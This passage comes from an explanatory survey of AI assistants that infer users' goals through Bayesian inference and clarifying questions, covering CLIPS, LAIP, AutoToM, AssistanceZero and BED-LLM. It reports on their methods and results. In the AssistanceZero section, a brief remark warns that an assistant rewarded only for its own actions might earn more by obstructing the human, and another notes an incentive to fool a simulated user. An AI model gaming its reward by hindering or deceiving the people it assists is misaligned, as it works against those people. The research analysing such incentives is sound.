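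GUIDE's lead over OPEN is large, but OPEN ran on a smaller language model, GPT-5.4-mini, and the imaginary investors had the linear utility that GUIDE assumes. The version of GUIDE that asks only for comparisons achieves nearly all of the lead, so the lead comes mostly from the survey-based prior and the better dimensions. The full set of question types helped slightly in the first five turns but then did harm, with regret more than doubling between turns 5 and 15. Tiwari and colleagues suspect that late questions of a rarely used type disturb a posterior that already fits well. They did not test the free-text update on its own, so nobody yet knows whether its scores match what real investors mean.

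## CLIPS and its successors: a language model scoring what people say and do

Unlike GUIDE, the earlier system CLIPS models how people come to say what they do. It assumes that a person first makes a plan and then puts part of it into words, and it uses a language model to estimate how likely those words are given the plan. A programmer lists the possible goals, all start with equal prior probability, and the language model supplies part of the likelihood. This is nearly the reverse of the division of labour in OPEN and Agentic-Priors.

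*Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) introduced CLIPS, short for cooperative language-guided inverse plan search. Inverse planning infers what people want from what they do. A planning program computes how a sensible person would pursue each possible goal, and Bayes' rule raises the probability of the goals that fit the person's actual moves. Cognitive scientists developed inverse planning as a model of how people infer one another's intentions.

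### From a goal to a sentence

The main test of CLIPS is a grid puzzle called Doors, Keys & Gems. A human wants one of four coloured gems, which often lie behind locked doors. A key opens one door of its own colour and then disappears. A robot can fetch keys, hand them over and open doors, but only the human can pick up a gem. CLIPS controls the robot in six steps:

1. It lists every goal and gives each the same probability.
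2. For each goal, it plans for the human and the robot together. The planner estimates the cost of reaching the gem after each possible move and turns the costs into probabilities with the noisily rational formula.
3. When the human moves, it multiplies each goal's probability by the probability of that move under the goal's plan.
4. When the human speaks, it lists the short commands that someone with this plan might want to give, such as "robot hands human a red key". A command contains up to three actions, and only those worth mentioning.
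5. The language model, which has 18 examples of commands and their English versions in its prompt, gives the probability that each command would come out as the sentence the human said. CLIPS averages over the commands and multiplies the goal's probability by the result.
6. The robot takes the action with the lowest expected cost.

For a sentence $u$, a plan $\pi$ and possible commands $c$, step 5 computes

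$$P(u \mid s, \pi) = \sum_c P_{\text{LM}}(u \mid c)\,P(c \mid s, \pi)$$

If $C(s,a;\theta)$ is the cost still to come when the robot does $a$ and the goal is $\theta$, step 6 chooses

$$a^R = \arg\min_a \sum_\theta b(\theta)\,C(s,a;\theta)$$

The joint plan in step 2 makes this user model richer than a model of a person who works alone. The modelled human expects help and can say "I'm getting the red key, can you get the blue one?" But unlike the human in the paperclip example, the modelled speaker picks at random among the commands that fit the plan, without considering whether the robot might misunderstand.

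CLIPS also leaves the robot's own moves out of the evidence. Otherwise a robot that had been standing still would look for joint plans in which it stands still, and conclude that the human doesn't need help.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues used base models, which are trained to continue text but not to chat, because these models spread probability more widely over different phrasings. For the puzzle they used curie, which OpenAI had shut down by January 2024, so nobody can reproduce those results exactly.

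### One ambiguous request

Here is an example with invented numbers. The yellow gem is behind a red door on the right, the green gem behind a red door on the left, and the blue gem behind a blue door straight ahead. Each red door has a red key near it. The human takes one step to the right and says, "Can you pass me the red key?"

If someone wants the yellow gem, stepping right gives a total cost 2 lower than stepping left. The cost is 2 higher if they want the green gem and the same if they want the blue gem. With $\beta = 1$, the probabilities of stepping right are 0.88, 0.12 and 0.50, respectively.

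Suppose the plan for the yellow gem yields three equally likely commands, and the language model gives the human's sentence a probability of 0.06 under the first, 0.01 under the second and 0.002 under the third. The average is 0.024. The green gem's plan yields the same commands, because they mention only the colour of the key, so its average is also 0.024. The blue gem's plan needs a blue key, and its average is 0.0003.

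| Gem | Prior | Step to the right | Sentence | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow | 0.33 | 0.88 | 0.024 | 0.875 |
| Green | 0.33 | 0.12 | 0.024 | 0.118 |
| Blue | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.0003 | 0.006 |

The step alone would have given the yellow gem a probability of 0.59, and the sentence alone 0.50. Together they show which red key the human means. Suppose finishing the job costs 10 if the robot fetches the red key that suits the gem, 20 if it fetches the other one, and 16 with either key if the human wants the blue gem. The expected cost is then 11.2 for the right-hand key and 18.8 for the left-hand key.

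The robot's best action may not be the one that best serves the human's most likely goal. In one of the paper's test problems, the human asks the robot to unlock a red door, but there are two red doors. Opening one is the quickest way to the more likely gem but puts another likely gem out of reach. The other door leads to both gems, and CLIPS opens that one. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also tested a version that draws one goal at random from the posterior and follows the plan for that goal. This version opened the riskier door 66 per cent of the time.

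### How well CLIPS reads instructions

The researchers wrote 30 puzzle problems and 25 problems in VirtualHome, a simulated household. In one household problem, the human puts three plates on the table and says "Could you get the forks and knives?", and the assistant has to work out how many to bring. The researchers also showed the puzzle problems to 100 people in the United States, who each judged 15 of them. Participants marked the gems the human might want and the keys or doors the robot should help with.

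In the table, precision is the share of the robot's choices that were correct, and recall is the share of the correct choices that it made. Plan length is relative to CLIPS.

| | Probability of true goal | Precision | Recall | Plan length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Puzzle** | | | | |
| CLIPS | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Instruction only | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 1.26 |
| Moves only | 0.31 | 0.43 | 0.40 | 1.68 |
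| Literal reading | – | 0.65 | 0.54 | 1.55 |
| GPT-4V | 0.29 | 0.39 | 0.37 | – |
| Human participants | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.85 | – |
| **Household** | | | | |
| CLIPS | 0.63 | 0.87 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Instruction only | 0.37 | 0.59 | 0.96 | 1.33 |
| Moves only | 0.25 | 0.61 | 0.84 | 1.30 |
| Literal reading | – | 0.64 | 0.70 | 1.48 |

CLIPS was better than the average participant at choosing how to help. Its probabilities for the gems correlated at 0.93 with the participants' average ratings, compared with 0.85 for the median participant.

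However, these people were onlookers. The researchers scripted the moves and instructions, and the simulated human who completed each task followed a joint plan of the kind CLIPS assumes. The study therefore shows that CLIPS interprets a scripted request much as an onlooker would. It does not test whether real people act and speak as the CLIPS likelihood assumes.

GPT-4V, OpenAI's 2023 model for text and images, performed poorly, but its result is weak evidence about present-day models. Many of its errors came from misreading the picture, such as overlooking which gem lay behind which door, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues expected it to do much better with a symbolic description. *CEMIR vs. FISER* (2026) compares CLIPS with Tomcat, a later system without a Bayesian layer. Tomcat uses worked examples to prompt a language model to reason about ambiguous instructions, and it matched human participants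 on a test built for this task.

CLIPS inferred the wrong goal in one puzzle problem, where the human took a poor route to the gem they wanted, and the robot confidently did the wrong thing. In the main test, CLIPS stopped updating once it had received the instruction. When it kept updating on the human's later moves, precision and recall on the puzzle both rose to 1.00, so an assistant can recover from a misleading start if it continues to update.

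### Listed goals and no questions

CLIPS has to check every possibility. In the puzzle, it considers 528 combinations of 4 goals, 4 assumptions about how the human weighs effort, and 33 values of $\beta$. It also lists the commands for each plan. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that this breaks down when there are many goals, plans and commands. They also chose by hand which actions are worth mentioning, and for the household they derived their own estimate of the remaining cost. Using CLIPS to plan a holiday would mean writing all of this again, starting with a list of possible holidays.

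The other limit is in step 6, where the cost $C(s,a;\theta)$ is calculated as if the robot will know the goal from the next step onwards. This approximation, called QMDP, makes planning much easier but ignores the value of gathering information. A question would score no better than a pause of the same length, because the formula treats the uncertainty as gone after either one. CLIPS also cannot speak, and the researchers proposed adding clarifying questions and a planner that accounts for how the robot's beliefs will change.

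*Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025) addresses both limits with a kitchen robot system called BALI. A language model proposes dishes that fit the cook's words and actions, scores them, and revises the list as cooking continues. BALI asks a question when its uncertainty about the dish exceeds a penalty for interrupting, which is highest just after it has asked one. It picks the question with the largest expected information gain. Because the test for interrupting measures only its uncertainty about the dish, BALI may ask the cook to choose between two dishes that need the same next ingredient.

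In 967 simulated cooking sessions, BALI took an average of 4.9 unnecessary steps without asking questions, compared with 11 to 13 for the other methods. With about two questions per session, its average fell to 4.1, or 3.1 with a larger language model. The simulated cooks never made mistakes, and the only trials with people were three sessions with colleagues from the research group.

### A language model in place of the planner

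*Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham, 2025) presents LAIP (LLM-augmented inverse planning). Its main change is to use a language model instead of a planner to predict what a person with a given goal would do, which removes the need for formal rules about what each action does. The language model proposes hypotheses about what the person wants and estimates how likely each possible action is under each hypothesis. Code then applies Bayes' rule. LAIP infers what a person wants by watching them but does not choose how to help, so it covers only the inference part of an assistance game.

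Gelpí and colleagues tested LAIP on a scenario in which a man walks past three restaurants. He passes a Chinese restaurant, goes far enough to see that the Japanese one is closed, and returns to eat Chinese food. The most likely explanation is that he likes Japanese food best and Chinese second. Among 20 hypotheses, LAIP gave this one a probability of 48.4 per cent. The language model, GPT-4o, gave the hypothesis 11.9 per cent when a single prompt told it to do all the steps, and 1.2 per cent when asked directly. When the Japanese restaurant was open and the man still turned back, LAIP gave the same hypothesis 0.3 per cent.

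They then ran ten such walks with seven language models and compared the results with an exact Bayesian calculation. In one version, code computed the posterior from the language model's likelihoods. In another, the language model received the prior and the likelihoods and computed the posterior itself. The table gives the correlation between each version's probabilities and the exact ones.

| Language model | Code computes posterior | Model computes posterior | All steps in one prompt | Direct question |
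|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.61 | −0.10 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.74 | 0.52 | 0.13 | −0.10 |
| Gemma 2 | 0.68 | −0.06 | – | – |
| Mixtral | 0.64 | 0.24 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | −0.02 | 0.17 | −0.15 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.04 | −0.11 |

Code did better for every model except GPT-4o, though with five runs per walk the advantage was statistically clear only for Mixtral and Gemma 2. These models all date from 2024 or earlier, and the best of them could already do the arithmetic without code. The first column shows that even with exact arithmetic, the five weaker models reached only 0.55 to 0.74, because their likelihoods were poor and later calculation can't correct them.

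Asking for one probability at a time also made a large difference. Even GPT-4o's score fell from 0.97 to 0.80 when it had to do all the steps in one prompt, and to 0.22 without instructions to work through likelihoods. Explicit structure can therefore improve a language model's inferences even when the model can do the calculations.

When actions are open-ended, a person may do something that the system did not list. In another test, a colleague named Alice, played by a language model, chose her lunch on four occasions. Each time, LAIP predicted six possible choices, measured how similar the wording of her real choice was to each, and used the similarities as weights. Alice ate Thai food once, and her other choices reflected circumstances such as illness and being in a small town with only fast food. She liked both Thai and Indian food, and LAIP gave the two a combined probability of 0.37,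 against 0.05 when the language model judged directly. The direct judgement gave 0.62 to cheap, plain or comforting food. LAIP had estimated how likely each lunch was under each preference, and a fast-food lunch in a town with nothing else is likely under almost any preference, so it is weak evidence of what she likes.

*Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (Mangalindan, Gokhale and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar method to a robot that builds a block structure with a human. Each partner sees a picture of the target from only one side. For each of four possible pictures, a small language model, GPT-5.4 nano, predicts what a human with that picture would do and compares the predictions with the human's actual moves. Ordinary code checks that the robot's moves are physically possible. Five graduate students needed 5.2 steps on average with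 this robot and 6.4 with a version that did not estimate their goal, but a difference that small among five people is only suggestive.

### AutoToM: choosing what to model

In CLIPS and LAIP, the designer decides which hidden variables matter. *AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) leaves this choice to a language model. Given a story and a question about someone's mind, the model proposes the fewest hidden variables that could answer the question, such as what the person wants, believes or has seen. It then samples a few possible values for each variable and estimates every probability that links them, such as how likely an action is given a belief and a goal. Code combines these probabilities into a posterior.

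AutoToM then gives the model $M$ a score for how well it answers the question $q$:

$$U(M,q) = -H\big(P(q \mid X)\big) - 0.02\,|M|$$

Here $X$ is what AutoToM has taken from the story, $H$ is the entropy of the answer, computed with natural logarithms, and $|M|$ is the number of hidden variables. If the score is below −0.693, AutoToM adds a variable or includes one earlier time step.

In one story, a florist starts arranging roses without knowing that a monkey has damaged them, and AutoToM must infer whether she believes they are fresh. It first uses the state of the roses and what she might have seen, and gives both answers a probability of 0.50. The entropy of 0.693 and a penalty of 0.04 for using two variables give a score of −0.733, which is too low. AutoToM then adds her goal of making a beautiful bouquet and the fact that she is using these roses. The probability that she thinks they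 are fresh rises to 0.97, and the score rises to −0.195.

On five sets of test questions, AutoToM answered 80.9 per cent correctly. GPT-4o, the language model it runs on, answered 63.4 per cent correctly on its own, and AutoToM with hand-chosen variables answered 82.7 per cent correctly. AutoToM needed about 30 calls to the language model per question.

The score rewards certainty, whether or not it is justified. When there are two possible answers and three hidden variables, AutoToM stops as soon as one answer is about twice as likely as the other. If the first model doesn't settle the question, AutoToM looks for one that does. This suits a test in which every question has an answer, but an assistant that chose its user model this way would tend to discard the uncertainty that should lead it to ask the user questions.

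When AutoToM always used every step of the story, accuracy fell to 78.0 per cent. With correct probabilities, extra evidence should not lower accuracy on average, so errors probably build up as AutoToM multiplies more of the language model's estimates together. Zhang and colleagues report that these estimates can be inaccurate when several hypotheses are similar. This matters for inferring preferences, because the competing hypotheses often differ only slightly.

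### AssistanceZero: learning the inference from practice

AssistanceZero uses neither a list of goals nor a language model. Laidlaw and colleagues built it for a Minecraft game in which a human wants to build a particular house and an assistant helps without seeing the plan. The space measures 11 × 10 × 10 blocks, and there are about $10^{400}$ possible houses. Both players gain a point for each correct change to a block and lose a point for each incorrect one.

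A standard reinforcement-learning method, PPO, failed at this. Early in training, most of the assistant's blocks were wrong, so it learned to do almost nothing. Rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks helped slightly, but Laidlaw and colleagues warn that such an assistant might earn more reward by keeping the human from building.

In AssistanceZero, a neural network predicts the human's next action and the type of block that belongs in each position from the game's history. A tree search then uses these predictions to try out sequences of moves before choosing one. The network's predictions take the place of the posterior. The network learns to make them from many practice games in which the true house is known afterwards, so no part of the system applies Bayes' rule explicitly.

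Those practice games need a simulated human, and the team compared eight. Two that were trained only to earn reward predicted real players' actions very badly and finished 96 to 97 per cent of a house in five minutes, compared with 42 per cent for real players. Models that imitated recordings of five people predicted actions well but built too slowly, finishing 13 to 18 per cent in the same time.

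The best simulated humans combined imitation with a search for rewarding moves. They predicted actions nearly as well as pure imitation did, and had built 40 to 44 per cent of the house after five minutes. This is a reason for caution about inverse planning, which usually starts from a nearly rational planner.

With one of these combined models as its partner, the AssistanceZero assistant built 26 per cent of the house and cut its partner's actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate an expert helper, much as developers first train chatbots on example answers, built 3 per cent. Real players rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, the imitating assistant's at 1.7 and an expert human helper's at 4.0. They were impressed by how AssistanceZero learned from corrections. After a player removed one or two wrong blocks, it would remove others like them.

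Laidlaw and colleagues propose training chatbots in the same way. The actions would be messages, and the hidden intent would be a task description drawn from a large collection. A language model would play the human, prompted with the description and perhaps fine-tuned on real chats. A second language model would judge at the end whether the assistant had completed the task. Because the reward depends on the task description, the assistant would earn no reward for fooling the simulated human, and it would have a reason to ask clarifying questions when the opening message is vague.

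In CLIPS, the language model scores a sentence that a person has already said. In this proposal, it would produce the sentences, and the assistant would learn what they tend to mean from many conversations, without computing a likelihood. The Minecraft paper does not test the proposal, but simulating users with a language model is now common. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) describes prompted role-play as the dominant kind of user simulator for training assistants. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) reports that such simulators tend to be more cooperative and orderly than real users. An assistant that has practised only with them may not have learned what a confused or inconsistent request means.

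## BED-LLM: hypotheses, answers and questions from one language model

In CLIPS, a programmer lists the goals and a planner predicts people's moves, so the language model only judges how someone would phrase a request. BED-LLM (Bayesian experimental design with large language models) has no such list or planner. Choudhury and colleagues designed it to find out what a user wants, or some other hidden fact, by asking questions. A single language model proposes the hypotheses, predicts the user's answers and drafts the questions. Ordinary code discards hypotheses that don't fit the user's answers and calculates which question is most informative.

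This makes BED-LLM easy to apply to a new task, but the designer has to decide whether the language model generates the intent or the answer first.

### Two joint distributions from one model

Expected information gain depends on a joint distribution, which gives the probability of every combination of an intent $\theta$ and an answer $y$ to the question $q$. Probability theory allows two ways of building it:

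$$p(\theta)\,p(y \mid \theta, q) \;=\; p(y \mid q)\,p(\theta \mid y, q)$$

Choudhury and colleagues call the left side, where the intent comes first, the prior–likelihood pairing, and the right side, where the answer comes first, the data–estimation pairing.

With a language model, the two sides differ. The model assigns probabilities to text in reading order, and training doesn't force "penguin, yes" and "yes, penguin" to have the same probability. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model asked for an animal gives "penguin" a probability of 0.1. Asked first to guess the answer to "Does it live in Antarctica?", it gives "yes" a probability of 0.3, and it then gives "penguin" a probability of 0.8 after a yes and 0.05 after a no. Although no one has answered the question, the overall probability of a penguin is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.275, nearly three times as high as before.

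*Probability Consistency in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, in theory, the total probability of a text is the same whether a model learns it forwards or backwards. Real models only approximate those probabilities. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that swapping the two halves of an "and" statement changed the conditional probabilities derived from language models, and that the size of the change varied substantially between models and subjects. The paper warns that the change may reflect the wording of the measurement rather than the models' beliefs. Either way, designers face the same problem, because their system has to calculate with those probabilities.

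### Why the hypothesis comes first

To calculate information gain, BED-LLM needs only samples of the first variable in the pairing, but it needs probabilities for the second because it has to compute an entropy. Language models are good at producing plausible samples of complicated things, but their probabilities over long texts are a poor measure of uncertainty. It therefore makes sense to put the simpler variable second.

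In most conversations, the answer is simpler than the hypothesis. Choudhury and colleagues give the example of a user who wants a piece of Python code. Given the code, a language model can estimate how likely the user is to answer yes to a question about what it should do, and the entropy of that yes-or-no answer is meaningful. The entropy over all possible programs, given a yes, is much less meaningful, partly because many different programs do the same thing. For this reason, they also suggest treating the program's output as the hidden variable instead of its text. They would choose the other pairing if the hypotheses were simple and the answers complex. That pairing could also suit a scientific problem where a trusted simulator can generate the data.

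Putting the hypothesis first also makes the prior a separate part that the designer can replace. The data–estimation pairing only implies a prior, which can change with the question, as in the penguin example, even though an assistant's current belief about a user should not depend on what it is about to ask.

BED-LLM is limited to multiple-choice questions so that the entropy of the answer stays easy to compute. It cannot work out the value of an open-ended question, although GPT-4 learned far more from open-ended questions than from comparisons in the OPEN study.

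### One turn of the loop

The main test is Twenty Questions, a game in which the questioner must identify a hidden person, animal or object from short answers such as yes and no. Here $\theta$ is the hidden item. Each turn has six steps:

1. The language model reads the conversation and writes a list of candidates that fit all the answers so far. It writes them as one list, from a prompt that asks for variety, because separate requests tend to return the same few names.
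2. For each candidate, the language model gives the probability of every answer the user has given. If any of these is below 0.2, the code rejects the candidate. Candidates from the previous turn stay if they also fit the newest answer. The aim is to have at least 15, and the language model gets up to three attempts.
3. The code removes duplicates and gives every remaining candidate the same probability.
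4. The language model drafts 15 questions that would split the candidates into roughly equal groups.
5. For each question, the language model predicts how each candidate would answer, and the code calculates the expected information gain.
6. BED-LLM asks the best question and adds the answer to the conversation.

BED-LLM asks "Is it …?" when only one candidate is left or when naming a candidate is the most informative question. A correct guess ends the game.

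Step 5 computes information gain from the answers alone, as the uncertainty about the answer minus the average uncertainty left once the candidate is known. With 15 questions and 15 candidates, this takes 225 predictions per turn. A short list of candidates seems to be enough for choosing between questions. In one game the researchers examined closely, five questions ranked in the same order with 10 candidates as with 85.

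### When the intent does not settle the answer

The question about thrash and death metal comes from a longer example by Choudhury and colleagues. The questioner already knows that the famous person is male and was born in the 20th century, and the candidates include Barack Obama, Steve Irwin and Elvis Presley. The entropies, in bits, are illustrative:

| Question | Entropy of the answer | Average entropy once the person is known | Information gain |
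|---|---|---|---|
| Is this person European? | 0.97 | 0.17 | 0.80 |
| Is this person an artist? | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.15 |
| Does this person prefer thrash metal over death metal? | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.01 |
| Was this person born in the 19th century? | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An entropy of 0.97 corresponds to a probability of about 0.4 that the answer is yes. The 0.17 would result if the language model were about 97.5 per cent sure of the answer for each candidate. The answer therefore largely rules out the candidates that don't fit it. For the question about metal, 0.88 is the entropy of a 70 to 30 guess.

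Some earlier systems assumed that the intent completely determines the answer, so they had no second column of entropies. *Active Preference Inference using Language Models and Probabilistic Reasoning* (Piriyakulkij, Kuleshov and Ellis, 2023) describes a shopping assistant that works out which of ten listed products a customer wants. All ten start with equal probability. GPT-4 drafts eight questions and judges whether a yes or a no to each would be consistent with each product's description, scoring 1 if it would and 0 if not. The assistant asks the question expected to leave the least uncertainty, then sets the probability of every product that contradicts the reply to zero.

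Under that assumption, the answer's average entropy is zero once the intent is known, so a question's information gain equals the entropy of its answer. The question about metal then scores 0.89, slightly below the question about Europe and well above the one about artists, even though the artists question is actually 15 times as informative as the metal one.

Rounding each prediction to 0 or 1 can make the error even larger. For example, suppose the language model assigns a preference for thrash metal a probability of 0.55 under five of ten candidates and 0.45 under the other five. The true information gain from asking about it is 0.007 bits, but after rounding, the question appears to split the candidates perfectly and gain a full bit. The system then asks it and deletes five candidates based on a nearly random answer, with a 0.45 probability that the correct candidate is among them.

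The shopping test was unlikely to expose this problem. GPT-4 also played the customers, with the target product in its prompt, so customer and assistant probably agreed on most answers. Piriyakulkij and colleagues found that, on 150 tasks, their assistant did better after three questions than GPT-4 alone did after four, whether or not GPT-4 was prompted to reason before asking.

*CA-BED* (Arnould, Aziz and colleagues, 2026) later tested more directly how treating answers as certain affects accuracy, using DeepSeek-V3.2 to play Twenty Questions with 111 common items. Uncertainty of Thoughts, an existing method that treats every answer as certain, found 60.4 per cent of the items, only slightly more than the 57.7 per cent that the language model found by itself. It stopped after 7.2 questions on average. Separating 111 items takes at least 6.8 perfectly even splits, so the method was halving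 its list almost as fast as possible but often ended on the wrong item. When the researchers moved every certain prediction part of the way towards even odds and let the system stop at 80 per cent confidence, success rose to 90.1 per cent and the average game lengthened to 12.8 questions.

In murder mysteries with five suspects, softening the certainties raised success only from 29 to 33 per cent, while having the language model write out a probability for each answer brought it to 46 per cent. Arnould and colleagues asked for written numbers because many current chat models either don't expose their text probabilities or put almost all the probability on one answer. BED-LLM instead reads its likelihoods from the text probabilities, so if almost all the probability is on one answer, it is effectively assuming certainty again, even though nobody chose that assumption.

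### Results in Twenty Questions

Choudhury and colleagues used three sets of 100 targets each: animals, celebrities and "things", which range from clothing to mythical creatures. The questioner was given the category but not the list of targets. They tested six language models from 2024 and 2025, and in the main test the same model asked and answered the questions.

BED-LLM had the highest success rate for every model in every set. Its success rate was on average 37.4 percentage points higher than when the same model was simply told to play the game, and more than twice as high in over half of the cases.

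With GPT-4o on animals, the full method succeeded in 93 per cent of games, the data–estimation pairing in 70 per cent and prompting in 45 per cent. Keeping the calculation but taking hypotheses straight from the language model, without the filter, reduced success to 25 per cent, which is worse than using no calculation. GPT-4o often proposed animals that earlier answers had excluded, and a question chosen to separate those animals is of little use. GPT-4o made this mistake more often as the conversation grew longer.

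So checking hypotheses against the earlier answers matters at least as much as the formula for information gain. This check also suits a language model, because the model only has to compare one animal with one answer at a time. To propose an animal that fits 12 answers, it has to reconcile all of them at once. LAIP benefited in the same way from prompting for one probability at a time.

Another variation concerns the likelihood. BED-LLM shows the language model the candidate and the new question but hides the rest of the conversation. Once the animal is known, the earlier answers should be irrelevant to the next one. The table gives success rates in per cent for five of the models, first with the conversation hidden and then with it shown:

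| Language model | Animals | Celebrities | Things |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 93 / 86 | 86 / 83 | 64 / 57 |
| GPT-4o mini | 88 / 85 | 72 / 63 | 49 / 43 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 95 / 89 | 84 / 70 | 62 / 61 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 79 / 80 | 55 / 44 | 55 / 54 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63 / 67 | 58 / 56 | 26 / 24 |

Hiding it was better in 13 of 15 cases, though many of the individual differences are within the margin of error for 100 games. More context makes the language model's probabilities worse here, although in principle it should make no difference.

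With Qwen2.5-72B, 100 games about animals took 26 minutes with prompting, about two and a half hours with BED-LLM, and over 41 hours with the data–estimation pairing, which has to compute the probability of whole names repeatedly. Leaving out the second entropy term saves no time because both terms use the same predictions.

A real user's answers do not come from the assistant's own model. To imitate this mismatch, the researchers had one language model ask the questions and a different one answer them. BED-LLM kept its lead, but a version that ranks questions only by how uncertain the answer is lost much of its advantage and often did about as well as plain prompting.

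Two other groups have since rerun BED-LLM with small models and found weaker results. Hartmann, Harvey and colleagues (2026), in *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs*, used the 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5 as questioners and the 72-billion-parameter version as the answerer. BED-LLM beat prompting in three of four settings but did much worse than prompting in the fourth, which used the 14-billion-parameter model on animals. It was also 25 to 36 times slower.

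Kriz, Berthon and colleagues (2026), in *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs*, ran it on Gemma-4-E4B, where a game took about 40 minutes. The gain over the same model reasoning on its own was modest, and in some categories BED-LLM did worse than the model without any reasoning. They suspect that the model represents the hypotheses and the answer probabilities too poorly for the calculation to help. That fits the table above, where the smallest model is far behind on animals and things. (Both groups propose training a language model to ask informative questions directly, which removes the calculation from the conversation.)

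### Film tastes

Choudhury and colleagues ran a second test on tastes in films, which are harder to identify than animals. They took the film ratings of 200 real people from MovieLens and had OpenAI's o3 turn each person's ratings into a paragraph about their tastes. A language model with this paragraph in its prompt played the user.

BED-LLM's hypotheses were also paragraphs. It worked with at least five at a time where possible and compared eight questions per turn. Each question had four specific answers and "none of the above". The questioner recommended ten films before the first question and after each of the user's five answers. The model playing the user rated them from 1 to 5 by how well they fitted its paragraph.

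BED-LLM's recommendations received higher ratings than those from prompting or from the version that uses only the uncertainty of the answer, though the gaps were smaller than in Twenty Questions. Its benefit was clearest when the questioner and user were models from different families. At least one of these pairings, with Qwen2.5-72B asking and GPT-4o mini answering, hurt prompting instead of BED-LLM, although a mismatch should hurt the method that relies on predicting the user's answers.

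However, the study gives only limited support to explicit preference inference. The questioner writes its recommendations from the conversation without averaging over the paragraphs, so the explicit beliefs affect which questions it asks but not how it turns the answers into recommendations. The ratings came from real people, but a language model gave the answers and judged the films, and even language models from different companies may resemble each other more than they resemble a person.

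### A support without weights

BED-LLM uses a uniform distribution over hypotheses, although the language model could have supplied a prior. Choudhury and colleagues discarded the model's own probabilities because it remained overconfident even with careful prompts and a higher sampling temperature. Arcanjo and colleagues did something similar for preference weights when they kept the language model's estimates but set the spread by hand. BED-LLM goes further by also discarding the model's judgement of which hypotheses are more likely.

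The language model still determines the support, because a candidate gets no probability unless the model generates it. Unlike OPEN's list of features, this support can change after every answer. But it includes only a handful of candidates at a time, and will rarely include one that the model seldom generates.

BED-LLM also gives equal weight to every candidate left in the posterior. If the language model gives each of five answers a probability of 0.95 under one candidate and 0.25 under another, Bayes' rule would favour the first by nearly 800 to 1. BED-LLM treats the two as equally likely, because both pass its threshold of 0.2. A single answer with a probability of 0.19 under a candidate removes it, however well that candidate fits the other answers. The candidate cannot return, because every new list has to pass the same check. One untypical answer can therefore rule out the user's true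 intent for the rest of the conversation.

The filter is therefore a crude approximation to Bayes' rule. It works well for questions with clear answers, where wrong candidates fall far below the threshold. It also avoids wrongly removing candidates after a question like the one about metal, because probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7 are both above the threshold.

Twenty Questions can't show how much ignoring the weights hurts performance, because each target appears once and the sets deliberately mix common and obscure items. The animals, for example, include the giraffe, the aye-aye and the blue dragon sea slug. Since each item is equally likely to be the answer, a prior that favours familiar ones would be a handicap. In real requests, some preferences are much more common than others, such as wanting a weekend in Paris rather than Pyongyang.

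In the dinner example from the beginning, the language model put the probability of a peanut allergy at 0.001 when the true rate was 0.1, and the assistant did not ask. Suppose the assistant instead gave equal probability to each of 15 imagined users. The probability of an allergy would be 0.067 if one of them had it and 0.33 if five did. Asking would then be worth 0.47 or 0.33, respectively, far above its cost of 0.05, so the assistant would correctly ask. But it would also ask if the true rate were 0.001, when asking is worth only 0.02. The assistant stays uncertain, which gives it a reason to ask and to defer, but its uncertainty depends on how the language model responded to a prompt for a varied list as much as on any knowledge of people.

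Omitting hypotheses from the support is more serious, because it also makes the questions that would reveal the omission look uninformative. Kriz and colleagues trained one model to ask informative questions about a fixed, mixed set of 100 animals and another to do so for a set of 100 mammals, and told both that the target was an animal. For the mammal set, "Is it a mammal?" has an information gain of about zero, since the answer is yes for every candidate. The model trained on mammals was much worse at finding other animals than the model trained on the mixed set, and worse than the same model without this training. It was also worse than the mixed-set model at finding mammals.

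The same thing can happen at dinner. If none of the listed users has an allergy, they would all answer no to "Do you have any allergies?", so the assistant concludes that it would learn nothing by asking. BED-LLM can still recover if another answer, such as "no satay tonight", prompts the language model to add an allergy to its next list.

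## GOOD: inferring goals that were not listed in advance

BED-LLM can replace its candidates after every answer, but it still looks for a single intent that stays the same throughout the conversation. *Open-Universe Assistance Games* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025), the first version of *Flexible Agent Alignment*, instead models a user whose set of goals can grow, shrink and change as the conversation goes on, and it does not list the possible goals in advance.

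### A game with a changing set of goals

Srivastava and colleagues proposed open-universe POMDPs in 2013 for problems with an unknown number of objects, such as the items in a shop a robot has never visited. Ma and colleagues treat goals as such objects. The hidden part of the state at time $t$ is a set $\{\theta_t^1, \theta_t^2, \dots\}$ instead of one fixed $\theta$. The transition function gives the probability of the next set of goals as well as the next state of the world, and the reward is the number of current goals that the state satisfies. In their example, a shopper starts with the goal "buy cake ingredients". After some questions this becomes "buy vanilla cake ingredients for 12", and the shopper adds "don't buy dairy". Once an item is in the basket, it is no longer a goal.

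In an open-universe game, the human and the machine still share a reward that only the human knows, and the machine still chooses between learning more and getting on with the job. But results that depend on a known prior, such as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' reduction to a POMDP, no longer apply. The open-universe game needs a prior over every goal that might arise and over how goals change, and nobody supplies one. Without it, there is no correct posterior to check the assistant's beliefs against and no best policy to compute. Ma and colleagues don't claim that their method is optimal or that its beliefs converge on the user's goals.

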